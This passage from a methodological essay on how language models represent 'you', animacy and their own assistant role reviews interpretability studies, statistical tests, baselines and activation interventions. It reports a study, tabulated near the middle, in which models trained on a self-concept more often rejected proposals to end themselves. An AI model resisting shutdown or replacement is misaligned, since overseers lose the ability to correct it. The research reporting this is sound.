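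Kim and colleagues' method for finding a mind-attribution direction could also help build an experience axis. They compared activations for answers that affirm and deny mental states, such as a robot's consciousness. As a control, they also asked about physical properties of the same subjects, such as the robot's durability. Without that control, the direction might only distinguish "yes" from "no".

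Models may not separate mental properties as sharply as people do. *Machine Theory of Mind* collected 185,120 judgments from language models, covering 16 kinds of agent and 65 mental capacities. The overall pattern resembled human judgments, but the contrasts between capacities were weaker. Metzgar gave the 13 characters from the 2007 study to a model without chat training and also found two dimensions, but each mixed experience with agency. The second dimension correlated at 0.72 with people's experience scores and at 0.50 with their agency scores, and only the correlation with experience was statistically reliable. A researcher who defines four axes therefore has to check whether the model's activations distinguish them.

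### The model's own role

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) measures which character a model is playing. The researchers prompted Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to play 275 characters and recorded the models' activations as they responded. Chat training produces a helpful default character, the Assistant. The axis is the difference between the average activation for the Assistant and the average for the other characters. It closely matches the direction along which the characters differ most.

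In its account of the research, Anthropic places evaluators, consultants and analysts near the Assistant end of the axis, and hermits, bohemians, ghosts and leviathans at the other end. Humans appear at both ends, so the axis is not a scale from machine to human. Models without chat training have a similar axis, and its Assistant end is associated with therapists, consultants and coaches. The Assistant's role therefore seems to draw partly on human professions, even though the character describes itself as an AI.

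When the researchers pushed activations away from the Assistant end, some models generated fictional human life stories for themselves and claims of years of professional experience. The intervention changed the role they played, but they were still the same software. It also doesn't show how these models represent AI systems in general.

A model's position on the axis can change without any intervention. It stayed near the Assistant end in conversations about coding, but moved away when users pressed the model about its own nature or shared painful feelings. *The Assistant Axis* concludes that training "only loosely tethers" models to the default role. This is a problem for studies of "you" and "I", because a long series of questions about consciousness could change the role under study. Asking each question in a new conversation avoids much of this drift.

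#### Features active during questions about the model

An older study looked at individual features. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, asked Claude 3 Sonnet questions such as "What is it like to be you?" and "How do you feel?" They listed the features that were most active, leaving out any that also responded to "What is the weather today?" The list includes features for:

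- robots and other machines that a text refers to as "she", "her" or "his"
- ghosts, souls and angels
- AI systems that become self-aware and threaten humanity
- statements that machines lack consciousness or emotions
- "I", "me" and other first-person words
- employees in service jobs

Some of these features contradict one another. A feature for souls and a feature for machines without consciousness can't both describe what Claude is, but both could be useful when it writes an answer about itself. Templeton and colleagues similarly note that a model may use features related to emotions when telling someone that it has none.

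The weather question is also a weak control because it contains no "you" and isn't about feelings. Asking "How does Anna feel?" would show which features respond to feelings in general, and asking "Can you tell me the weather?" would show which respond to any request addressed to the assistant.

One feature responded to dialogue and assistants. When the researchers forced it to a strongly negative value and asked Claude "Who are you?", Claude called itself "a person who is here to help you" instead of an artificial intelligence made by Anthropic. Like the invented life stories, this shows that a model's self-description can change while the underlying system stays the same.

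#### "I am" and "you are"

A post on the forum LessWrong, *The Geometry of Self-Other Distinction in Language Models*, tried to separate a model's representation of itself from its representation of the user. It derived one direction for a trait such as "evil" from the model's own responses and another from the same responses presented as the user's messages. The two directions were often nearly perpendicular.

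This is weak evidence. The post has no quantitative evaluation of its interventions, and it carries a moderation notice about its quality. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions tend to be nearly perpendicular anyway. The post reports that the directions were stable across samples, so random noise is a less likely explanation. But the first direction came from responses the model wrote under instructions to show or suppress the trait, and the second came from messages it read under a neutral prompt. The difference between writing and reading could explain the result even if the model has no representation of a self.

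### What "you" refers to when someone addresses a model

If Anna tells a chatbot "You are very patient", it isn't obvious what she is addressing. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) summarises four candidates proposed by the philosopher David Chalmers: the model itself, the hardware that runs it, a virtual instance spread over several machines, and the one he prefers, the thread of processing that makes up one conversation.

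Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, tested what happens when training supplies an answer. They gave five open-weight models short question-and-answer texts that identified "I" with one of five things: the model's weights (its learned parameters), the running instance, the model family, its goal or its preferences. The texts defined when something counted as the same self but expressed no wishes about survival. Afterwards, the researchers asked about an identical copy running elsewhere and about proposals to end whatever the model had learned to call itself:

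| "I" refers to | Says an identical copy is itself | Accepts replacement by an identical copy | Change in rejecting proposals to end its referent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added definition | Under 1% | 47% | – |
| Weights | 70% | 74% | +45 points |
| Running instance | 0% | 11% | +52 points |
| Model family | 39% | 74% | +27 points |
| Goal | 80% | 95% | +8 points |
| Preferences | 83% | 84% | +24 points |

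Without the extra training, the models almost never referred to an identical copy as themselves, even though it had the same weights, goal and preferences. This fits the idea that "I" refers to the running instance better than it fits the other four candidates. But the models may have treated any second deployment as a different thing without having a settled referent for "I".

The training texts defined what counts as the same model, which makes the trained models' answers about copies less surprising. For example, the texts about weights stated that anything with the same parameters is "you". The answers in the last column go beyond what the texts taught, because no text suggested that the model should resist anything. But those figures are limited, because gpt-oss-120b gave a clear decision before training in only 9 of 64 answers about replacing its parameters, and the average excludes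 the rest. All the answers were choices in hypothetical scenarios. They show that training can change which referent a model's answers assume, but they don't show which referent is correct.

#### The assistant as a character

*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) provides evidence for another candidate, the character the model is playing. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct wrote one-sentence news summaries while playing 22 personas, including a librarian, a pirate and a dragon. The model then judged, either as the default Assistant or as one of the personas, whether it or someone else had written each summary.

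The default Assistant gave an average probability of 0.89 to having written the librarian's summaries, but only 0.05 to having written the pirate's. If "you" referred to the weights, both probabilities should have been high, since the same weights produced both sets of summaries. When the model judged summaries in the persona that had written them, the average was 0.78. The Assistant tended to give lower probabilities to having written the text of personas whose activations were farther from its own (correlation −0.88).

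These answers also don't fit the idea that "you" refers to a single conversation, because the Assistant gave a probability of about 0.85 to having written its own earlier summaries, which it had written outside the current conversation. "You" could refer to a character instead, but that isn't the only possible explanation. The Assistant also claimed to have written summaries that came from a version of the model without chat training, so it may treat "Did you write this?" more like "Does this sound like you?"

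The Assistant seems to be an especially useful reference point for the other personas. G. measured how uncertain the model was about each next word as it read a summary. For distinctive personas such as the pirate, the most useful comparison was with the Assistant's uncertainty about the same text. If the model's uncertainty is 3 bits per word as the Assistant and 2 bits as the pirate (invented figures), the pirate has a 1-bit advantage and is more likely to say it wrote the text. G. also tried 22 other personas in the Assistant's place. For seven of the eight most distinctive personas, the Assistant was among the three best reference points. G. suggests, as speculation, that the model is weighing "I wrote this" against "the Assistant wrote this".

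The two studies used different models. Hao and Ho asked about a copy, which favoured the running instance, while G. asked about authorship, which favoured a character or a style. "You" may not have one fixed referent for a language model, just as "you" said to a shop assistant can mean either the individual or the shop.

#### Specifying the referent in an experiment

The earlier test sentence, in which Anna turns to a chatbot and says "You are very", leaves all these possibilities open. A researcher could narrow them down with different contexts:

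| Intended referent | Context before "You are very" |
|---|---|
| Weights | Anna copied the chatbot's parameter file to a new disk. She turned to the file and said, |
| One conversation | Anna had opened a chat with the chatbot ten minutes earlier. She spoke to that one chat and said, |
| Model family | Anna had used every version of the chatbot since the first. She spoke to the whole series and said, |
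| Character | Anna had given the chatbot's patient, joking character the name Max. She turned to Max and said, |

These addressees could differ in animacy even though they belong to the same AI system, because the file resembles an ordinary object and Max resembles a person in a story. Each context again needs a matching version in which Anna addresses Tom. All four texts describe someone else's chatbot, so to study how a model represents its own role, the researcher would have to put the same distinctions into messages addressed to the model itself.

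## Choosing and reading the statistical tests

Two sets of animacy scores will almost always have different averages, whether they are for different pronouns or for "you" said to different addressees. A statistical test estimates how often a difference at least as large would appear if there were no underlying difference between the sets. Li chose rank-based tests because the scores did not follow a normal distribution.

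### From ranks to p-values

The Kruskal-Wallis test checks whether any of several groups tends to score higher or lower than the others. It puts all the words in order and replaces each score with its place in that order. Here are nine invented scores:

| Group | Scores | Ranks | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 1.0, 1.4, 2.1 | 1, 2, 4 | 2.33 |
| Second person | 3.0, 3.3, 9.0 | 7, 8, 9 | 8.00 |
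| Third person | 1.8, 2.5, 2.8 | 3, 5, 6 | 4.67 |

If the groups were alike, each mean rank would be close to the overall average of 5. The test measures how far they stray from it:

H = 12 / (N(N + 1)) × Σ n(mean rank − (N + 1)/2)²

N is the total number of words, n is the number in one group, and Σ is the sum over the groups. In the example, H = 12/90 × 3 × (2.67² + 3² + 0.33²) = 6.49. Changing the score of 9.0 to 9,000 would not change H, because the word would still rank ninth.

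The p-value is the probability of getting an H at least this large if the groups are alike. There are 1,680 ways to divide nine ranks into three groups of three, and 18 of them give an H of 6.49 or more, so the exact p-value is 18/1,680, or 0.011. Software often uses an approximation that works better for larger groups and gives 0.039 here. By convention, researchers call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

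A significant H shows only that the groups are not all alike. Dunn's test then compares them in pairs, dividing each difference in mean rank by its standard error, √(N(N + 1)/12 × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)), which is 2.24 for every pair here:

| Pair | Difference in mean rank | z | p-value | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second and first | 5.67 | 2.53 | 0.011 | 0.034 |
| Second and third | 3.33 | 1.49 | 0.136 | 0.204 |
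| Third and first | 2.33 | 1.04 | 0.297 | 0.297 |

The last column uses the Benjamini-Hochberg correction because running three tests gives three chances of a false result. The correction multiplies the smallest p-value by 3, the next by 3/2 and the largest by 3/3. Accepting only results with adjusted values below 0.05 is meant to keep the expected share of false findings among them to no more than 5 per cent. In this example, only the difference between second and first person has an adjusted value below 0.05.

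### What Li's tests found

Li ran the tests separately at each layer, with these significant results:

| Comparison | BERT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Animals above humans | All layers | Layers 1, 2, 10 and 11 |
| Humans above objects | All layers | Layers 1 to 11 |
| Human nouns above pronouns | All layers except 9 to 11 | Layers 1, 3, 4 and 5 |
| Any difference between first, second and third person | Layers 3, 4 and 6 | None |
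| Second and third person both above first | Layers 3 and 4 | None |

At layers 3 and 4 of BERT, second-person forms had the highest average, but their difference from third-person forms was not significant. At layer 6, the Kruskal-Wallis test was significant, but none of the pairwise comparisons were. So the only evidence that BERT distinguishes between grammatical persons on this axis is that first-person forms scored lower than the rest at two layers.

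The pattern across layers is also less clear than it looks in the table. The gap between the first- and second-person averages is slightly larger at layer 2 (0.50) than at layer 3 (0.45), but it is not statistically significant at layer 2, where the scores within each group vary more. A non-significant result at one layer and a significant one at the next are not evidence that the difference appeared between them.

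For the pairwise comparisons, Li used the R package dunn.test, which by default prints one-sided p-values that the user should compare with 0.025. Li reports the results as "p < 0.05" without specifying whether the p-values are one-sided. If they are, the threshold was equivalent to a two-sided threshold of 0.10.

### When no significant difference means something

Li's set has only five English second-person forms, so a test on them can easily miss a real difference. It is more useful to ask which sizes of difference the data rule out. A confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for the difference, and an equivalence test checks whether all of those values are small enough to ignore.

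To run an equivalence test, the researcher chooses a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. The common version uses two one-sided tests, one to reject a difference below the negative margin and one to reject a difference above the positive margin. Both tests reject at the 5 per cent level when the whole 90 per cent confidence interval lies between the two margins.

Approximate intervals for the difference between second and third person at layer 3 can be calculated from the means and standard deviations in Li's tables. They are expressed here as a share of the distance between the object and animal averages, and a positive value means that second-person forms are more animate:

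| Model | Estimated difference | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1% | −2% to 5% |
| GPT-2 | −38% | −189% to 113% |

Neither difference is significant, but the BERT result is much more informative. In BERT, the groups would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 10 per cent but fail one with a margin of 3 per cent. In GPT-2, second-person forms could be far below or far above third-person forms, so we can conclude almost nothing from the test. The intervals assume that the averages are roughly normally distributed, which is doubtful for GPT-2 because of its extreme scores.

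A good margin would be based on a difference that is easy to interpret, such as the gap between "she" and "it" on the same axis. A margin based on the distance between animals and objects would be lenient, because Li built the axis to make that distance large.

Even an observed difference of exactly zero may not show equivalence. In *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), an intervention on activations left nearly all the generated text unchanged, including 1,126 of 1,164 cases for Qwen3-1.7B. The model always output its most probable next word, so the text could change only if a different word became the most probable. *What Would Falsify It?* therefore does not count the zeros as evidence of equivalence. Similarly, "kind" could be the most probable word after "You are very" for both a nurse and a dog but with different probabilities, and the generated text would not show the difference.

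### Counting the layers

The three BERT layers with significant differences between grammatical persons have to be judged against the total number of layers Li tested. If no difference exists, 24 independent tests have about a 71 per cent chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05, and about a 12 per cent chance of producing three or more.

All three significant layers are in BERT, and 12 independent tests would produce three or more false positives only about 2 per cent of the time. But nobody singled out BERT in advance, so the relevant figure is the chance that at least one of the two models would produce that many, which is about 4 per cent.

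These figures are approximate because the layers are not independent. Each layer updates the activations from the one before, so a chance difference at layer 3 is likely to remain at layer 4. If layers moved together in blocks of three, the 24 tests would amount to eight independent tests, and a single false result would show up as three significant layers. The chance of at least one false result would then be 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34 per cent. If all 12 layers of each model moved together, it would be 1 − 0.95², or about 10 per cent.

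Li's paper describes the Benjamini-Hochberg correction only for Dunn's tests and mentions no correction across layers. Applying the correction to the 24 Kruskal-Wallis tests would leave all three results significant only if their largest p-value was at most 0.00625 (3/24 × 0.05). The paper does not give exact p-values, so readers cannot check this.

A permutation test could account for the correlation between layers without modelling it. A researcher would randomly reassign the labels "first", "second" and "third" among the 31 pronouns, keeping the original numbers of ten, five and 16, and repeat all 24 tests. Each pronoun would keep its own scores at every layer, so the correlation would stay intact. After thousands of reassignments, the share with three or more significant layers would replace the figure of 12 per cent.

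The number of false positives grows with the number of tests. Testing each of BERT's 768 dimensions at the 0.05 level would give about 38 on average if none had a real effect. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) notes that many findings about the insides of models rest on small sets of examples, and calls on statisticians to develop methods for testing many hypotheses at once in studies that screen thousands of neurons.

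### An axis tested on its own words

The noun results are significant at so many layers that correcting for the number of tests hardly affects them. Their weakness is that Li tested the axis on the same animal and object nouns used to build it. An axis built this way will separate any two groups of words, including random ones.

Suppose that each of 45 "animals" and 45 "objects" is a list of 768 random numbers with a standard deviation of 1. In each dimension, the difference between the two group averages has a variance of 1/45 + 1/45 = 2/45. The squared differences add up to about 768 × 2/45 = 34.1 over all dimensions, so the averages are about √34.1 = 5.8 apart. The axis runs along the line between the averages, and individual words vary along it with a standard deviation of about 1. The groups are therefore about 5.8 standard deviations apart and hardly overlap, although there is no real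 difference between them.

With 50 independent dimensions, the distance is √(50 × 2/45), or 1.5 standard deviations. Activations in both of Li's models have 768 dimensions, but many vary together, so the effective number is lower and hard to know.

By coincidence, the animals and objects at layer 3 of BERT are also about 5.8 standard deviations apart, if the misprinted columns are put in the right order. This means that the size of Li's gap and its tiny p-value are poor evidence of how well the axis measures animacy. The gap itself is probably not due to chance, since BERT is very unlikely to represent dogs and lagoons alike.

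#### Why humans end up in the middle

The same circularity affects the ranking of animals above humans. If the human nouns in the random example are another 45 random lists, they are no more likely to lie towards one end than the other, so their average falls close to the midpoint. Noise alone therefore produces the order animals, humans, objects, with large gaps between them.

Suppose instead that humans and animals are equally animate, and that their real distance from objects is 5.8, the same as the chance distance. The axis then also reflects chance features of the particular animal and object words chosen. Human nouns don't share the chance features of the animal words, so on average they land only 75 per cent of the way from objects to animals. A researcher would wrongly conclude that the model represents animals as more animate than humans.

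At layer 3 of BERT, human nouns were 62 per cent of the way along the axis. The average pronoun was at 47 per cent, about where a word unrelated to the axis would fall. The comparisons between first, second and third person aren't circular in this way, because no pronouns were used to define the axis.

Neuroscientists had the same difficulty with brain scans. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on statistics in the study of neural networks, describes how analyses that weren't independent of each other produced spuriously large correlations between brain activity and behaviour.

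#### Held-out words and a second axis

Scoring only words that were left out when building the axis removes the part of the gap that is due to chance. A researcher could divide the nouns into five parts, build the axis from four, score the fifth, and repeat until every noun has a held-out score. In the random example, held-out animals and objects would have the same average score.

A noun's singular and plural forms have to be held out together, because "ants" is not really a held-out word if "ant" was used to build the axis. Li's 47 animal nouns cover only 26 animals, most of which appear in both forms.

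Held-out scores vary more by chance than standard formulas predict. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) measured this variation by running a complete probing procedure on pure noise, and its test therefore assumes a spread 1.4 times as large as the formula gives. A study of how models represent "you" could calibrate its own procedure the same way.

Even held-out animals might rank above humans because the axis runs towards animals, and so could capture farms, fur or small size along with animacy. A second axis from objects to humans, again tested with held-out words, would check this. The ranking is convincing if animals still rank above humans on that axis. If humans come first instead, the order depends on which group the researcher put at the end of the scale, and the agreement with human ratings that Li reports would be much weaker evidence.

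### What each baseline tests

A baseline repeats the analysis under conditions where the effect of interest should be absent. Different baselines remove different things, so each has its own null hypothesis, the assumption that the test tries to reject:

| Baseline | Null hypothesis | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the labels "animal" and "object", then rebuild the axis | The labels have no connection with the activations | The axis may follow size or scenery instead of animacy |
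| Score the words on random directions | The axis separates the groups no better than an arbitrary direction | Circularity |
| Repeat the analysis on an untrained model | Training adds nothing to what the words and random layers already provide | The trained model may have learned something other than animacy |
| Train the probe on arbitrary labels | The probe would do equally well at memorising labels unrelated to the property | Depends on how the labels are assigned |

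The first baseline is a permutation test, in which the researcher repeatedly shuffles the labels, rebuilds the axis and measures the gap again. In the random example, shuffled labels would also give gaps of about 5.8, so the original gap would be no larger than expected by chance. The p-value is (1 + the number of shuffles with a gap at least as large as the original) / (1 + the total number of shuffles). With 20 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, and with 100 it is 0.0099.

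Random directions are far too weak a baseline when the axis is built from the same words it is tested on. In the random example, the two averages typically differ by about 0.2 standard deviations along a random direction, compared with 5.8 along the constructed axis. Random directions are a more useful baseline for pronouns. "I" and "you" differ in many ways, so they may be separated along almost any direction, and the baseline shows whether they are unusually far apart along the animacy axis. Axes built from other pairs of noun groups, such as foods and buildings, would be a stricter comparison.

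#### Dead salmon and untrained models

The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analyses showed "brain activity" that predicted the emotions in the photographs, because they tested many points in the brain without correcting for the number of tests. The paper uses "dead salmon" for any analysis that produces an explanation in a system known to have no relevant mechanism.

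Untrained networks are useful baselines because they are easy to create. The paper compared BERT with 100 copies with random weights, using a linear probe to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The probe on the trained model easily beat guessing at every layer, but its performance was never statistically distinguishable from that of the probes on the random copies. When the probe identified parts of speech instead, only the middle layers of the trained model beat the random copies.

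The other layers can still contain the information, because much of it is in the words themselves and survives a pass through random layers. A third test in the paper, on the locations of places, kept the learned starting vectors of a small model, Pythia-160M, and randomised only the layers. The starting vectors alone accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in latitude and longitude, and after the random layers they still accounted for 38 per cent. The trained layers improved on that, most clearly near the end of the network.

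A probe on the starting vector for "you" can identify the addressee no better than chance, but random layers could still pass some information from "dog" or "stone" to "You" without any learning. A researcher who finds that "You" differs between the dog and the stone should therefore run the same test with random layers. The versions in which Anna addresses Tom provide a stricter test, since random mixing should affect them about as much as the versions addressed to the dog or stone.

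The paper lists a random rotation of the activations as a baseline, but this would be useless here if the researcher rebuilt the axis afterwards. The axis would rotate with the activations, and every word would keep its old score.

#### Objections and a deeper problem

*The Dead Salmons* answers several objections in advance, including that the failures belong to particular methods and that better methods will fix them. It replies that many of the fixes so far, such as random baselines and held-out data, are statistical remedies that researchers have introduced case by case. It also exempts exploratory work, which aims to produce hypotheses instead of testing them. That exemption covers Li's observation about "I", which came from looking at a chart, but not the claim that animals rank above humans. No direct rebuttal appears to have been published, though the title of a later paper, *Null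 Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), suggests a limit to what random baselines can do.

More data and better baselines may not settle which direction is the animacy axis. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this problem non-identifiability, meaning that several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well. In 768 dimensions, infinitely many directions can normally separate 93 nouns perfectly under any labelling. Two directions that both separate every animal from every object could give "you" quite different scores. Researchers can rule out some directions by adding examples that distinguish between them, such as humans, tools and plants, and should report the range of scores that the remaining directions give "you".

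### Control tasks

Trained classifiers, or probes, need a further check because they can memorise. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave each distinct word a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. "Dog" might always be category 7 and "ran" always category 31, regardless of grammar. The probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task.

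For parts of speech, using activations from an older model called ELMo, two probes looked almost identical until the researchers added the control:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The network's extra 0.1 points could easily come from its greater capacity to memorise. The first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than the second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but the second was more selective (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because individual words are easier to recognise from the first layer.

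A probe's score on a control task may also depend on the model's activations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a different kind of probe, which scored 74.48 per cent on random labels and therefore looked unselective, although other checks in the same study suggested that it was selective. The paper considers whether the activations already contain information that helps with the control task. Since they are bound to encode word identity, low selectivity does not prove that the real property is missing.

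#### Random labels for "you"

Hewitt and Liang's method of giving each word a random label does not work directly for "you", because every example would receive the same label. The labels have to depend on the thing addressed instead. For example, every story about a dog could get one random label, every story about a stone another, and so on. A probe that does well on this control can recognise the nouns from the activation at "You".

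*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) offers a model for a second control. It tested whether probes could predict if transplanting an activation into another run would lead to the right answer. Activations from early reasoning steps succeeded more often, so a probe might predict success just by detecting the step. One control gave each step a fixed random label, and another shuffled the real labels among activations from the same step. All 50 main probes beat the shuffled-label control.

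The equivalent test for "you" shuffles the labels "talking" and "ordinary" among stories about the same noun. If the probe does no better with the real labels than with the shuffled ones, it has learned nothing about animacy in the story beyond what can be predicted from the noun.

Another control is to shuffle the labels over the whole dataset. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) did this ten times and averaged the results. The probe then can't memorise a consistent label for each word, so its accuracy on new examples should fall to chance. This control can show that the real labels are connected with the activations, but the probe may still have learned only a list of words.

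### Near-perfect accuracy

Animacy is so easy to read from activations that high accuracy means little. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Look at the Other Side*, trained probes on five-word sentences made up of a subject, a verb and an object. The probe read the activation of one word and had to judge whether the subject was animate. These are the accuracies for Sheared-Llama-1.3B, a small model that reads from left to right:

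| Word the probe reads | Within the sentence | Word on its own |
|---|---|---|
| First word | 0.547 | 0.482 |
| Subject noun | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Verb | 0.994 | 0.491 |
| Fourth word | 0.996 | 0.482 |
| Object noun | 0.943 | 0.499 |

The probe scored perfectly at the subject noun even when the model saw the noun alone, so the score doesn't depend on context. The probe could have learned separately whether each noun is animate.

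A probe on the fourth word, which comes between the verb and the object and is usually "the" in English, identified the animacy of the subject 99.6 per cent of the time. The activation at that word carries information about a noun earlier in the sentence, which doesn't mean that the model represents the word itself as animate. The activation at "You" could also carry information about an earlier noun, so the accuracy worth reporting is that on stories in which Anna addresses Tom and the dog or stone is only mentioned.

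Feng and colleagues ran a control with random labels. Its accuracy at the subject noun was 0.520, and they concluded that the probe was highly selective. They don't specify whether each noun kept the same random label throughout. If every sentence received its own label, accuracy near 0.5 was inevitable, and the control can't rule out that the probe memorised nouns.

### What counts as one observation

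A p-value also depends on how many independent observations the researcher claims to have. A study of pronouns samples several things at once, and more of one does not make up for too few of another:

| What the study samples | What more of it would establish | Number in Li's study |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | That the average for "you" does not depend on a few odd sentences | Up to 30 per word |
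| Words | That a result holds for other nouns or pronouns | 139 nouns and 31 pronouns |
| Prompts | That a result does not depend on one wording of a story | None |
| Models | That a result holds for language models in general | 2 |

Li ran the tests on each word's average across its sentences, so they don't account for how much that average might change with another 30 sentences. Thousands of sentences would make the score for "you" more precise, but there would still be only five second-person forms, and English has hardly any others. The tests also treat the five forms as independent observations, even though they are related ("yours" and "yourself" contain "your").

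In the proposed experiment on addressees, the pronoun is always "you", so the nouns and wordings are sampled instead. Suppose a researcher uses 40 nouns in 25 wordings each, for a total of 1,000 prompts. Prompts about the same noun resemble one another, so together they give less information than 1,000 independent observations. A standard approximation divides the total by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per noun and ρ is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 prompts are equivalent to 1,000/13, or about 77, independent observations. Running the same prompt twice adds no information, because the model computes practically the same activation each time.

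A safe approach is to calculate one result per noun and test those results. For the talking stone, this would be the difference of differences, which was 0.7 in the earlier example. If talking had no effect, positive and negative results would be equally likely, so ten positive results out of ten nouns would have a two-sided p-value of 2/2¹⁰, or 0.002. Five out of five would give 2/2⁵, or 0.06, so this test needs at least six nouns to reach 0.05, however many prompts the researcher writes for each. The wordings also need checking, for example by leaving out one at a time to see whether the result changes.

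Claims about models are the hardest to support, because most studies include only a few models, and some of those are closely related. The main analysis in *What Would Falsify It?* used two Qwen models and one Llama model. The Qwen models behaved alike and the Llama model did not, but the paper does not attribute this to model family, because the two families also differ in tokenizer, training data and architecture. If "you" scores higher for dogs than for stones in one Qwen model, a second Qwen model is a weaker test of that result than a model from another developer.

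## Testing whether the model uses what the probe finds

Even if a probe passes every statistical check, it shows only that the activation at "You" contains information about the addressee. Testing whether that information affects what the model writes next requires an intervention.

### Why readable information can go unused

Each component of a model processes an activation through its own learned weights, and its output may not depend on the direction that a probe has found. For example, a component might respond only to the direction (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to the invented animacy axis from earlier, (0.6, 0.8). The activations (4, 4) and (7, 8) have animacy scores of 5.6 and 10.6, so a probe can separate them, but the component's response to both is 0.8. If every later component worked this way, the model would write the same text after either activation.

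Mallory makes the general point in *Representation in LLMs* that a medium can vary in ways that the operations using it do not respond to, and that adding more kinds of variation does not add operations that use them.

Studies of grammar suggest that the gap between what a probe finds and what a model uses matters in practice. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) asked whether models do better on grammar tests when probes can recover more about sentence structure from their activations. They found that probing accuracy did not explain the test results.

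Attention might copy information about "dog" to "You" as a by-product of keeping track of the topic. The model could then write "hungry" because the activation at "very" draws on "dog" directly, and the information at "You" would be present but would not contribute to that choice.

### Adding, removing and swapping

In the formulas below, h is the original activation at "You", h′ is the changed activation, a is a vector of length one along the animacy axis, and h · a is the animacy score. The examples reuse the invented activations (4, 4) for "you" said to a dog and (3, 2) for "you" said to a car. Their animacy scores are 5.6 and 3.4.

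#### Adding a direction

h′ = h + αa

This raises the animacy score by α. Adding 2.2 to the car-directed "you" gives (4.32, 3.76), which has the same score as the dog-directed "you". The two activations still differ in the directions perpendicular to the axis, which the addition doesn't change.

The size of α matters because a push of 2.2 stays within the range that real addressees produce, while a push of 50 could create an activation unlike any the model has processed. Odd output would then be little evidence of how the model handles ordinary sentences. The position matters too, because near the last layer the activation at "very" feeds almost directly into the scores for the next word. An axis built from "dog" and "horse" might therefore raise the probability of animal words there even if the model never uses it. Changing only "You" avoids this problem, since the change can reach later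 tokens only through attention.

The method used to find a direction also affects what successful steering shows. The survey *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes directions built from contrasting inputs, as Li's was, from directions that an algorithm adjusts until the output scores highly for the concept. The second method selects a direction for its effect on the output, so success shows that researchers can steer the model with that direction, but the model may not use it on its own.

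#### Removing a direction

h′ = h − (h · a)a

Removal sets the animacy score to zero, but zero isn't neutral on this scale. The object nouns average 2.0 and the animal nouns 7.0, so a score of zero is further from the animals than an ordinary object is. A safer version moves every activation to the same typical score, s:

h′ = h − (h · a − s)a

With s = 4.5, the dog-directed "you" becomes (3.34, 3.12) and the car-directed one becomes (3.66, 2.88). Both now score 4.5.

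If removing the direction leaves the output unchanged, the model may still use animacy. The same information could lie along another direction or at another token, or a later layer could recompute it from "dog". Repeating the removal at every later layer rules out the last possibility. If the output changes, the cause could be the loss of another feature encoded along the same direction, such as size.

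#### Swapping activations between matched prompts

h′ = h(source)

Here the researcher replaces the whole activation at "You" in one prompt with the activation from a matched prompt. The swap transfers far more than animacy. If the source is the dog story, it may transfer the noun "dog" as well. A narrower swap transfers only the animacy score:

h′ = h + (h(source) · a − h · a)a

For the dog and the car, this swap is the same as adding 2.2. Its advantage is that the source prompt determines the size of the change. Distributed Alignment Search also swaps part of an activation, but it learns which part to swap.

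Both kinds of swap leave the rest of the text in place. After a swap from the dog story into the stone story, the model can still use the word "stone" when it processes "very", which conflicts with the information swapped in from the dog story. A small effect may mean that the model relies more on the noun than on "You".

#### Predictions for "you"

The three interventions lead to different predictions for the stories about Anna:

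| Change at "You" | Output that should change | Output that should not change | Random-direction control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the dog–stone difference to the score for the stone | After "You are very", "hungry" gains on "smooth" | "Are" remains the likeliest word after "You", and the model still answers "the stone" when asked who Anna is talking to | Push equally far in random directions |
| Set every animacy score to the same value | The dog and stone continuations become more alike | The choice between "smooth" and "shiny" for the stone | Set the scores on other directions to their averages |
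| Give the plain stone the talking stone's score | Its continuations move towards the talking stone's | When Anna addresses Tom, the same swap between the two stories has little effect | Swap scores along random directions |

Pushing the activations in a random direction tests whether the disturbance alone changes the output. In a space of 768 dimensions, a random direction typically overlaps with the animacy axis by about 1/√768, or 0.036, so a push of size 2.2 in a random direction changes the animacy score by about 0.08.

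Random directions are a weak control for tests that remove the animacy axis. Activations usually vary little along a random direction, so giving them all the same score along it removes almost nothing. A fair control is a direction along which activations vary about as much as they do along the animacy axis, such as one running from foods to buildings.

### A circuit for animacy in four models

Punzo and colleagues used interventions to look for animacy circuits in GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B. Their test sentences were unfinished passives in pairs that differ only in the verb:

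- The victim was examined by the
- The victim was blinded by the

The first leads readers to expect a person, such as a doctor, and the second an inanimate cause, such as a flash of light. GPT-5.4 proposed the nouns and verbs, the researchers checked them by hand, and Llama 3.3 70B screened the sentences for plausibility. After a check that each noun and verb was a single token in every model, 9,532 of the original 20,000 pairs remained.

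#### Measuring the preference

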